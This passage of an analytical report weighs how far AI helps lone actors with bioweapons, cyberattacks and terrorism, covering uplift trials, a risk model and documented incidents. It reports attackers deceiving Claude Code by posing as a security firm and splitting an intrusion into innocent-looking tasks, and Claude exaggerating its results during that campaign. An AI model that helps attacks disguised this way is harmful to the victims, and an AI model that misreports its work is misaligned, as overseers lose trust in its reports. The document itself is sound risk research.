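Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this question in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind a chatbot. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on tasks that together resemble making a virus, using a harmless one. Their only training was in safety and, before the groups were formed, four hours on how to use AI. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

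The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

The result surprised nearly everybody. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict it. Thirty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, and the rest were specialists in biosecurity or virology.

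| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed by the trial's designers | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Predicted by the median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Predicted by the median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Predicted by the median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the work best, were the furthest out. They may have forgotten how hard it is for a beginner.

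The trial had only nine successes, so different results from one or two people could have reversed the finding. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62. At the top of that range, AI would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 17 per cent, so a large benefit remains possible. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

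AI looks more helpful in the detailed results than in the main one. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing human cells, one of the core tasks, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, and they finished about six days sooner. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks in a statistical model, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

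The trial also complicates the argument about tacit knowledge, because more than half of the novices without AI managed to grow cells, which supposedly takes hands-on training. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that watching someone work can replace part of that training.

When AI failed, it was often because its answers were wrong. One of the trial's senior authors says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the think tank RAND later reviewed the participants' conversations and also found frequent bad advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. This makes the trial less reassuring about the future, because better models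 can correct wrong answers much more easily than they can improve someone's poor manual skills.

A real attacker would face obstacles that the trial left out. Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one project. But participants had only 156 hours in the laboratory and could not study at home, whereas a determined attacker could take years. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped pay for the trial and advised on its design but had no authority over it.

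### Newer models and tests without a laboratory

AI helps novices far more with tasks they can do on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices worked on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

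One of the tests was SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Expert virologists averaged 22 per cent on the portions they took. Novices with AI scored 28 per cent, and the latest models alone scored between 55 and 61 per cent. The novices therefore missed many answers that the models could get right, either because they asked the wrong questions or because they didn't trust the right answers. An AI agent that directed the work step by step might reduce this gap, though a person would still have to carry out the work.

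Expertise seems to help people use AI well. In a trial that Anthropic reported in 2026 for its model Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates averaged 0.64 out of 1 on written planning tasks with AI and 0.37 without it. None of their plans looked fully workable to the graders. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, calls the evidence on laboratory work mixed and suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices, because they ask more precise questions and notice bad answers. No published trial seems to have tested experts with AI in a laboratory.

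OpenAI's results from 2026 are uneven too. Its GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8 per cent on questions about faulty laboratory procedures, below the experts' 54 per cent. The company has since released stronger models.

The choice of comparison also affects what a test can show. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans for rebuilding a dangerous virus but did no laboratory work. Some used Reflection's new model, Beam, and the others used Kimi K3, a rival model already on the market. Graders checked each plan for 14 elements. Beam's users scored lower, and Reflection considered this result when judging how much risk the release of Beam would add. The trial can't show how either model compares with the internet alone, because every participant used one of the two models.

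Anthropic and OpenAI have both set thresholds for when a model's biological abilities require stronger safeguards. Roughly, the lower threshold concerns helping people with basic training make known weapons, and the higher one concerns new and worse weapons. In 2025 both companies and Google tightened their safeguards as a precaution, because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background. Hong and colleagues' trial used models from that period, but it was too small to exclude a large benefit, so it doesn't give a cautious company reason to loosen its safeguards.

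None of these tests shows whether a novice could obtain what an attack requires. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged it difficult to say how much material barriers still hold novices back.

### What small improvements do to a long project

Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that help with a few steps will not enable a novice to complete the whole project. If a project has seven steps and the novice has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at each, the chance of completing all of them is 0.5^7, or 0.8 per cent. If AI guaranteed success at three of the steps, the chance would still be only 6 per cent.

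That is still a poor chance of success for any one person, but the eightfold increase matters in a society where many people might try. A modest improvement at every step, from 50 to 70 per cent, would have an even larger effect, bringing the overall chance to 8 per cent.

An attacker can also repeat a step that fails. With three independent tries at each of the seven steps, the chance of completing them all rises to 39 per cent, even without AI. That assumes the attacker notices each failure, is able to start again, and doesn't get caught or lose interest. A good adviser would help most with noticing and diagnosing failures, which was the weak point of Aum's programme.

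Probably few people who start work on a biological weapon would keep at it for long. Righetti combined case studies of terrorist plots with a survey of forecasters and estimated that, of those who work on such a weapon for a month, about 32 per cent would continue for three months, 8 per cent for a year and 4 per cent for two years. As a check, he also looked at how quickly people give up diets and gym memberships. If he is right, AI would have to speed novices up enough to succeed within a few months, because most would have quit by then.

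### From skill to expected deaths

Righetti then asks what a given amount of help would do to the number of deaths. He considers only lone attackers, which he defines as up to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, and only epidemics that kill more than 10,000. His model multiplies six numbers:

Expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

A is the number of people with enough money to try. L is the share who could build a known virus in a good laboratory, and O is the share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles such as getting materials and avoiding the police. R is the share who would attempt an attack in a given year. E is the chance that a release starts an epidemic, and D is the number of deaths if it does.

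He compares the present with a future in which AI has passed two thresholds and nobody has taken further precautions. AI passes the first when a randomised trial shows that it enables an extra 10 per cent of science graduates to build a virus as complex as influenza within three months. It passes the second when graduates using it can write an attack plan that a panel of national security judges scores at 7 out of 9. Teams with only the internet scored about 3.5 in an earlier RAND study.

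The table gives his rounded values, with an arrow where AI changes them. The last row multiplies the four rows above it.

| | Biologists with doctorates | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could build the virus (L) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would overcome practical obstacles (O) | 67% | 33% | 33% |
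| Would try in a given year, per million (R) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Expected releases per year | 0.006 → 0.012 | 0.002 → 0.044 | 0.0007 → 0.013 |

(Righetti's summary labels O as the share who would be "caught or stopped", but his detailed calculation uses it as a success rate, as here.)

Adding the groups gives about 0.009 releases a year today and 0.069 with AI. He puts E at 20 per cent, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is about 0.17 per cent today and 1.4 per cent with AI. His own figures are lower, at 0.15 and about 1.0 per cent, because he reports medians from simulations in which each number varies over a range.

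The 90 per cent intervals are very wide, at 0.02 to 1.4 per cent for the present and 0.15 to 13 per cent with AI. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year (146 to 35,000) to 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) with AI. These figures are also medians, and because the upper tail is so long, the average over all the simulations would be higher.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic was 0.1 per cent without AI and 0.6 per cent with it (interval 0.1 to 3.3 per cent), and their expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. They had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning before giving these estimates, so their rough agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would be.

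#### Where the increase comes from

In the model, AI multiplies the number of capable people by 11, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk by only seven. This is because most of the newly capable people are not biologists, and Righetti assumes that biologists with doctorates are the most likely to think of such an attack and try it. Using the rounded values, these biologists account for about 70 per cent of expected releases today and 18 per cent with AI. Sandberg and Nelson's model predicts this shift when a long chain of steps gets easier.

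Much of the increase comes from Righetti's assumption that twice as many people without doctorates would try if AI made success more likely. Laboratory trials can't test this assumption about motives. If R stayed at its present values, the rounded figures would give a risk of 0.8 per cent instead of 1.4 per cent.

R is the weakest estimate in the model, even without AI. For science graduates, Righetti uses 0.03 per million a year, or one person in 33 million, which is about four times the rate at which Americans have become public mass shooters. He counts anyone who puts in a month of work, even if they then give up, and he argues that public records miss many attempts. The rate still seems high for a crime that hardly any known terrorist has wanted to commit, and his own count of past cases suggested about 0.01 per million. If R were ten times lower for every group, all the risk figures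 would be ten times lower too.

The model's estimate could also be too low. Righetti tried a third threshold, at which AI helps to find a new virus likely to cause a pandemic like Covid-19. The yearly chance of an epidemic then rises only slightly further, to 1.3 per cent, but expected deaths rise to 52,000 because the epidemics are worse. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute have already used AI to design 16 working viruses, all of which infect bacteria and not people, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Designing a virus that can spread among people is a different problem, and Montague's objection that nobody can calculate that ability in advance applies fully here.

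#### Has AI reached the thresholds?

The models of mid-2025 had almost certainly not reached the laboratory threshold. Hong and colleagues, including Righetti, found that the share of people completing the core tasks was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI. Even the top of their confidence interval was an increase of about 11 points, on tasks easier than the one Righetti specifies. No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared, although Reflection says it has begun some. After seeing the 2025 result, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected that 7 per cent of people with AI would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11 per cent by 2030. They had badly overestimated AI in the first trial and may since have overcorrected.

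### What other forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts and 22 general forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing at least 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI reached several levels of ability, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

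A fivefold increase is close to Righetti's sevenfold one, but the two estimates are not independent, because he used answers from this survey to set his own numbers. They also cover different events. The institute counts laboratory accidents and attacks by states and large groups, which Righetti excludes, but he counts smaller epidemics.

AI has since met the virology condition, if the scores reported for the latest models are right. Yet the forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey put the risk far below 1.5 per cent. Those who answered twice gave a median of 0.3 per cent for a similar event in 2028 before they knew the trial's result, and 0.2 per cent afterwards. The panels were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that people give less weight to a test score once a model has achieved it and nothing terrible has followed.

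The forecasters would take a laboratory result more seriously. If a future trial found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it, their median forecast would be 0.7 per cent. If half of the novices succeeded with AI, it would be 1.3 per cent. The forecasts do not rise in proportion to novices' skill, presumably because the forecasters think most people would still lack the materials or the motive.

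### Screening orders for DNA

Biologists routinely order custom DNA from companies. DNA synthesis screening means that the company compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks that the customer has a good reason to want it. A lone attacker then has to get past another person, like Moutaux's arms seller, who can refuse the order or report it.

In Righetti's model, screening lowers O. The model multiplies its terms, so halving O for everyone would halve the risk at any level of AI ability. Screening therefore prevents more deaths as AI improves and the risk grows. It also works whichever AI model the attacker uses, including an open-weight one with its safeguards removed. It doesn't stop people who already have access to a pathogen, as the sender of the anthrax letters very probably did.

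When Righetti wrote, the American screening guidelines were not legally binding, and practice varied between companies. The United States has since imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA. Homeland Security Newswire reported that biosecurity experts gave the rules "tempered praise". Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million promised by OpenAI and Anthropic. Part of its job is to make sure AI does not help anybody build a biological weapon.

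### States and organised groups

This research focuses mostly on the lone attacker. Hersman and Nelson criticised AI companies' work on pandemics for the same focus, and the historical record supports them. Rhodesia's chemical and biological weapons programme killed hundreds of African nationalists in the 1970s, many times the nine people killed by biological terrorists over half a century. Righetti cites estimates that the Soviet Union spent about $35 billion on biological weapons and the United States about $700 million. Apartheid South Africa spent about $30 million, less than Aum spent on all its weapons of mass destruction.

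Righetti deliberately leaves out states and larger groups because he wants to know how much risk AI adds, and a government that already employs expert virologists gains less from an AI tutor than a novice does. Because his estimate excludes these actors, he calls it a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI. This is a fair defence of his model, but it doesn't justify neglecting the other actors. A 10% increase in a large risk can matter more than a tenfold increase in a tiny one, and nobody has measured either.

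Researchers may most need to study groups like Aum, which have money, some trained members and a wish to kill, but lack the right expertise. Such a group would have less trouble with materials than a lone attacker, and its members could check an AI system's answers against each other's knowledge. The published trials mostly test individuals, usually novices, so they give little idea of how much AI would help a group like this.

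A state programme also needs a large number of scientists to keep quiet. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned its extent only after a senior scientist in the programme, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. If AI did much of the scientists' work, a government could run such a programme with far fewer people who might expose it.

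## Cyberattacks by one person with AI

An AI agent can carry out most of a cyberattack itself, rather than just give advice, because the attack needs no laboratory, materials or manual skill. Investigators have documented individuals who used agents to attack hundreds of organisations. The victims lost money and privacy, but no one is known to have died from these attacks.

### How an intrusion divides the work

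A serious intrusion has traditionally involved several kinds of specialist. Researchers look for flaws in software and write exploits, programs that take advantage of them. Other people map the target's systems or trick employees into giving up passwords. Once inside, operators move from machine to machine, collecting more passwords and trying not to set off alarms. Analysts sort what the operators steal. If the aim is extortion, somebody also has to negotiate with the victim and launder the payment. The ransomware gang Conti, which locked up victims' files until they paid, had dozens of people on salaries and a department that recruited more, according to chat logs leaked in 2022.

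AI agents can now do some of the work at every stage before the extortion, though most hackers have used AI mainly to prepare. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. In 69 per cent of cases, the user had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, help develop tools such as malware. Only 54 users, or 6.5 per cent, had it help them move through a network they had already entered. The share of users rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of that period to 56 per cent in the second, though the paper notes that better detection may explain part of the rise. The study covered only accounts with enough detail to analyse, so its figures may not describe hackers in general.

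### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case of a state using AI agents. In mid-September 2025, the company detected what it believes is a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, an AI agent for programming, to attack about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

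People chose the targets and built the software that split each attack into small, innocent-looking tasks. They also deceived Claude by claiming to work for a security firm testing its clients' defences. The agents then mapped networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. A person had to approve the move from finding flaws to exploiting them, the use of stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and the final choice of what data to take. In one example, the agents worked for one to four hours and the human reviewer for two to ten minutes.

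Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, but that figure doesn't show how many people the campaign required. If 20 people each do a tenth of their former work, any of the 20 could still reveal the campaign to others.

Outsiders doubted that the attack was as autonomous as it sounded. *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act*, by the research firm Forrester, judged that it "wasn't quite autonomous nor fully agentic". Forrester also noted that only AI companies can see enough of how hackers use their models to report such cases, which makes the reports hard for anyone else to check. Claude also often exaggerated its results, claiming to have passwords that did not work and presenting public information as a discovery. In the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, the computer scientist Toby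 Murray suggests that this may explain why so few of the break-ins succeeded.

### One criminal, many victims

A year later a lone criminal broke into far more targets while supervising the AI much less. NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, a Reuters report from October 2026, describes what the security researcher Snorre Fagerland saw when he found the hacker's control software exposed on the internet. The hacker had written fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions and directed AI agents at online shops in four countries. The agents tried more than 1,200 sites and broke into those of more than 100 companies, a success rate of about 8 per cent. A successful break-in typically took 23 hours. Fagerland estimated that the AI cost about $5,000 for the whole campaign, or $50 per victim.

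Some of these victims lost little. The appliance maker SharkNinja said the hacker had reached only a separate site with product information, and the farm equipment maker Deere had no sign that anyone saw sensitive data. Reuters could not establish how much the hacker stole.

Other criminals have stolen a lot of data. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data theft and extortion collective. One of them broke into a software supplier and used that access to steal data belonging to about 200 of its business customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic concludes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-backed teams and individuals. It found no use of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, in any of these intrusions, so the intrusions show what hackers could do with weaker models.

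In these cases, the human mostly chooses targets, sets up the agents and turns the results into money. One operator, Taiwanese according to the security company Acronis, ran 12 agents against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries and took medical data from emergency services. Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks* reports that the agents did not communicate with each other, so he had to coordinate them. Commercial models helped him build the system but refused to look for or exploit flaws, so he turned to weaker models on rented hardware.

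In a South Korean case, extortion still required helpers. Police arrested seven people accused of stealing 8.2 million records from about 90 organisations, including hospitals. According to The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026), the group used AI tools on 60 of its targets. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seven arrested for using generative AI to hack 90 organizations* reports that an accomplice used Telegram to recruit people to phone victims and press them to pay. Police caught the other six suspects before the alleged ringleader, who already had experience in security testing.

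With AI, a less skilled person may also manage a big attack. Nine South Korean banks were investigating intrusions in October 2026, and the security company CrowdStrike suspects a 26-year-old in China who used Claude Code and a Chinese AI agent. CrowdStrike says he probably could not have done it without AI, according to CNA's *South Korea, Japan buffeted by hacks as AI lowers bar for cybercriminals*. This is the clearest claim in these cases that AI made an attacker more capable, but it rests on one company's judgement of what he could have done alone.

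#### How autonomous the attacks have become

In September 2026 Google said it had not yet seen criminals use a fully autonomous attack system on real targets, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention*. By November it had seen one, which Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes. The system, apparently run by Russian speakers, compared popular web software before and after each security update, worked out which flaw the update fixed, wrote an exploit and used it on sites that had not yet updated. A person still built the system and apparently preferred French websites as targets. Google said the intrusion methods were the same as before and only the speed and scale were new. Such tools also leave more traces than a careful human would.

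AI-assisted attacks can leave defenders little time to respond. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reports that an attacker planted hidden access on three servers at an internet provider within 13 minutes.

Some claims of autonomous AI attacks are poorly supported. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied a Chinese-speaking hacker whose AI agent chose targets and started attacks by itself, but the confirmed damage came from attacks he carried out by hand. The security company Dream reported that agents had attacked Taiwan's government with almost no human help. Security Affairs' *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* repeats Dream's claim that the agents compromised 85 accounts and then attacked a nuclear safety agency and seven energy companies. But TechRadar's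 *World-first autonomous end-to-end AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* points out that Dream published no technical evidence or confirmation from victims, and contradicted itself about whether the attackers had installed a backdoor.

The website *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 reported attacks involving AI between January 2023 and mid-November 2026. It classes 197 as attacks in which AI assisted a human and only 25 as attacks that AI ran on its own. At least two independent publishers reported only 57 of the 289. This lack of confirmation matters because security companies sell protection against these attacks, and AI companies have an interest in showing that they catch abusers.

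### Tests of what the models can do

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the testers know what the AI did. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes an April 2026 test in which the model became the first to finish the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May a newer version finished in 6 of 10, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. AISI reported that the newer Mythos also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts.

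Ten attempts is a small sample. If two models each had a 45 per cent chance of finishing each attempt, their totals would still differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress, because no model had finished it before.

The simulated networks had no active defenders and no security monitoring, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. In a real company, somebody might notice the intruder at step 5 and disconnect the machine. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* concludes from the April result that the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks". The test included no hardened networks, so it could not show whether that is true. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to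 clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI is building harder tests with active defences.

A criminal can also do well with an unreliable tool. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 83 per cent, provided that the attempts are independent and failures don't alert the victim. A criminal who doesn't care which company he robs can also try a different one after a failure.

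#### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

OpenAI grades its models' hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding which safeguards a model needs. In the 2025 version, a model counts as "High" if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It counts as "Critical" if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI worries that at this level one actor could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems.

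OpenAI first treated a model as High at launch in February 2026, as a precaution. On 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model and gave only a small group of testers access to its full hacking abilities. The designation is OpenAI's judgement of what the model could do without safeguards. It concerns breaking into computer systems, and a person who wanted to kill many people would still have to make those systems do something lethal.

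### From broken computers to deaths

The most expensive cyberattack on record shows how large that gap can be. In June 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a program that destroyed data and spread by itself between computers. It started among users of a Ukrainian accounting program and reached companies around the world within hours. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 computers. The White House put the total damage at $10 billion, but the attack caused no known deaths.

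In 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian officers over attacks on Ukraine's power grid and over NotPetya, which did $10 billion of damage. The six had a state's support, and others may have helped. Still, if so few people could do that much damage, a shortage of labour is probably not what has kept the death toll from cyberattacks low.

The table compares some attacks with two failures that nobody caused on purpose.

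| Event | Cause | Disruption | Known deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian power grid, 2015 | Attack | About 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours | 0 |
| WannaCry in English hospitals, 2017 | Attack | About 19,000 appointments cancelled | 0 |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Attack | $10 billion of damage | 0 |
| Synnovis blood-testing service, London, 2024 | Attack | More than 10,000 appointments postponed | 1 |
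| Faulty CrowdStrike update, 2024 | Software error | 8.5 million computers crashed | 0 |
| Texas winter storm, 2021 | Cold weather | More than 4.5 million homes without power, some for days | 246 |

The counts of zero deaths are probably too low, because it is hard to tell whether a sick patient would have lived if the computers had worked. In the Synnovis case, a London hospital found that a long wait for a blood test was one of several factors in a patient's death. The health economists Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay compared American hospitals hit by ransomware with others. They estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, from 2016 to 2021.

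If AI made such attacks ten times as common and nothing else changed, the same estimate would imply roughly 70 to 110 deaths a year among Medicare patients. The deaths would occur a few at a time in many hospitals and would be hard to attribute to anyone.

Cyberattacks have killed so few people mainly because staff can work around disabled computers for a while. Hospitals send patients elsewhere and go back to paper. After the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, engineers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand. These workarounds would have to fail for an attack to kill thousands.

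One way a cyberattack could do more harm is by causing a longer disruption. Not all the deaths in the Texas storm came from the power cuts, but about two thirds of the victims died of cold. A hacker would have to keep the power off for days in dangerous weather, which probably means breaking equipment that is slow to replace or undoing repairs as fast as engineers make them. In December 2025 hackers attacked more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million people. They damaged control equipment, but the heat and power stayed on.

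The disruption could also hit many places at once, leaving no neighbouring hospital or grid with capacity to spare. AI agents help an attacker do this most directly, because one person can run many of them in parallel. An attacker can also reach many victims through a shared supplier. The Straits Times' *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed* reports that a ransomware attack on one Japanese cloud provider cut off 495 companies and public bodies, and that a frozen food distributor had to halt shipments to 1,200 business partners. But the CrowdStrike error crashed computers in hospitals, airports and emergency call centres on the same morning without any confirmed deaths, so even widespread disruption may not kill anyone if the fault is quick to repair.

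A third possibility is an attack on the systems that prevent physical accidents. In 2017 intruders got into the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant, which are meant to shut the plant down before it explodes or leaks poisonous gas. The controllers shut the plant down, and the engineers who investigated found the malware. To cause such an accident, an attacker needs to understand the particular plant as well as its computers. The Cooling Tower result suggests that AI can supply some of that engineering knowledge, at least for a simulated plant that nobody is defending.

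Most people who now break into networks do not want to kill anyone. In 2020 ransomware shut down the emergency department of a hospital in Düsseldorf, Germany, so an ambulance took a critically ill woman to another city, where she died. Prosecutors later concluded that the delay had not caused her death. The hackers had apparently meant to extort the university next door, and when the police told them they had hit a hospital, they handed over the key to unlock its files.

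## Guns, bombs and drones with AI help

People planning shootings and bombings now ask chatbots questions they would once have typed into a search engine. Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova of the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, analyse twelve such plots in *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026). They looked only at operational use in Europe and North America, where AI played some part in preparing an attack, and excluded militants who used AI just to make propaganda.

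ICCT had identified at least eleven such plots since the beginning of 2025. Its article describes a teenager arrested in Montreal in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack, who police say may have used AI to plan it. By comparison, EU countries alone reported 45 completed, failed and foiled terrorist attacks for 2025. Chatbots therefore seem to have been used in a minority of plots, though police do not always publish what they find on a suspect's phone.

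Three attackers in 2025 used chatbots to prepare. On New Year's Day an American soldier, Matthew Livelsberger, blew up a Tesla pickup outside a hotel in Las Vegas after asking ChatGPT about explosives. In May Guy Bartkus, who had also asked a chatbot about explosives, bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. Prosecutors accused another man of sending him chemicals for the bomb. Three days after that bombing, a 16-year-old in Finland who had used ChatGPT to prepare stabbed three girls at his school. The two bombers were the only people who died in the three attacks.

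*AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports a deadlier case, in which an al-Qaeda-aligned cell used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the explosion at New Delhi's Red Fort in November 2025. The explosion killed more than a dozen people. Shortly before it, Indian police had seized about 2,900 kilograms of bomb-making material from people they linked to the same network. The cell had already managed to collect that material, which no chatbot could have done for it. All of these attacks killed far fewer people than the lone arsonist in Daegu, who killed 192.

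### Did AI make a difference?

ICCT chose its plots because they involved AI, so it has no similar plots without AI to compare them with. This makes it hard to say whether AI has made attacks more frequent. If a country has 40 plots a year, and the share of plotters who use chatbots rises from 10 to 50 per cent because everyone is using them more, the number of plots involving AI would rise from 4 to 20 even though the total stayed the same. In the EU, reported attacks fell from 58 in 2024 to 45 in 2025, while chatbot use was growing quickly. Other causes could have hidden a small increase due to AI, but probably not a large one.

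It is also unclear whether AI makes an attack more likely to succeed. A chatbot might correct a bomber's mistake, or it might give bad advice and leave a record that helps the police. Researchers could start by comparing how often plots are foiled when the plotters use AI and when they don't, but the two groups probably differ in age, ambition and skill. Police may also find out about chatbot use more often when they catch a suspect alive, which would skew the comparison.

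Twelve plots would be too few to reveal a change in deadliness even if all of them had succeeded. In the historical data, about 4 per cent of attacks that kill at least 10 people kill at least 100. At that rate, there is about a 61 per cent chance that none of twelve such attacks would kill at least 100. If AI doubled the rate to 8 per cent, the chance would still be 37 per cent.

AI companies often reply that their chatbots only repeat public information. OpenAI said this about the Las Vegas bombing, adding that ChatGPT had also warned against illegal acts. Google made a similar argument after researchers from CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-old boys planning attacks. Eight of the ten chatbots they tested helped in more than half of their responses, according to Malay Mail's *‘Happy shooting!’* (2026). Google said the researchers had tested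 an old model, and that its current one gave no "actionable" information beyond what was available in a library or on the open web.

The US Government Accountability Office's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes tests in which all four chatbots tried gave information that could assist an attack. The tests did not compare the chatbots with ordinary search, and Anthropic criticised this omission, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*.

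Public information can still be hard to use, because somebody has to find it, tell good advice from bad and adapt it to a particular place. A chatbot can do much of that in an afternoon. AI adds little for a man with a lorry or a kitchen knife, who needs almost no advice. It could help more with bombs, because amateurs often get them wrong. If the Columbine killers had had a competent adviser, their propane bombs might have worked and made the attack many times deadlier.

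A randomised trial like the ones in biology could measure how much AI helps with conventional attacks, at least with written plans, but no such trial seems to have appeared. The tests so far mostly measure what a chatbot will tell a user, which is useful for judging safeguards but doesn't show how much the answers help the user.

### What former Boko Haram members say

Boko Haram's insurgency in north-east Nigeria has killed more than 35,000 people over 17 years. Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at Cambridge, held 57 interviews with 27 former members. According to Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs*, they told her that foreign Islamic State fighters introduced AI to one faction from around 2023, and that both factions then set up units to manage access to commercial chatbots. Fighters wanted advice on weapons, explosives, surveillance,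 logistics and planning raids.

According to Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*, one former member said his faction used to send 200 fighters on a raid and might lose 60 of them, but learned with AI's help that it sometimes made sense to send only 20. If he is right, advice alone cut the number of fighters on some raids by nine tenths. But soldiers have long known about small, well-coordinated units, and the group was also learning from foreign instructors and its own losses.

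Juelich acknowledges that her interviews show what former members believed about AI, and that she can't determine whether it measurably improved the group's abilities. Her report contains no forensic evidence or company records to confirm that the chatbot conversations took place. ICCT cites her research as demonstrating how easily terrorist groups get past chatbots' safeguards, but interviews with defectors can't establish that.

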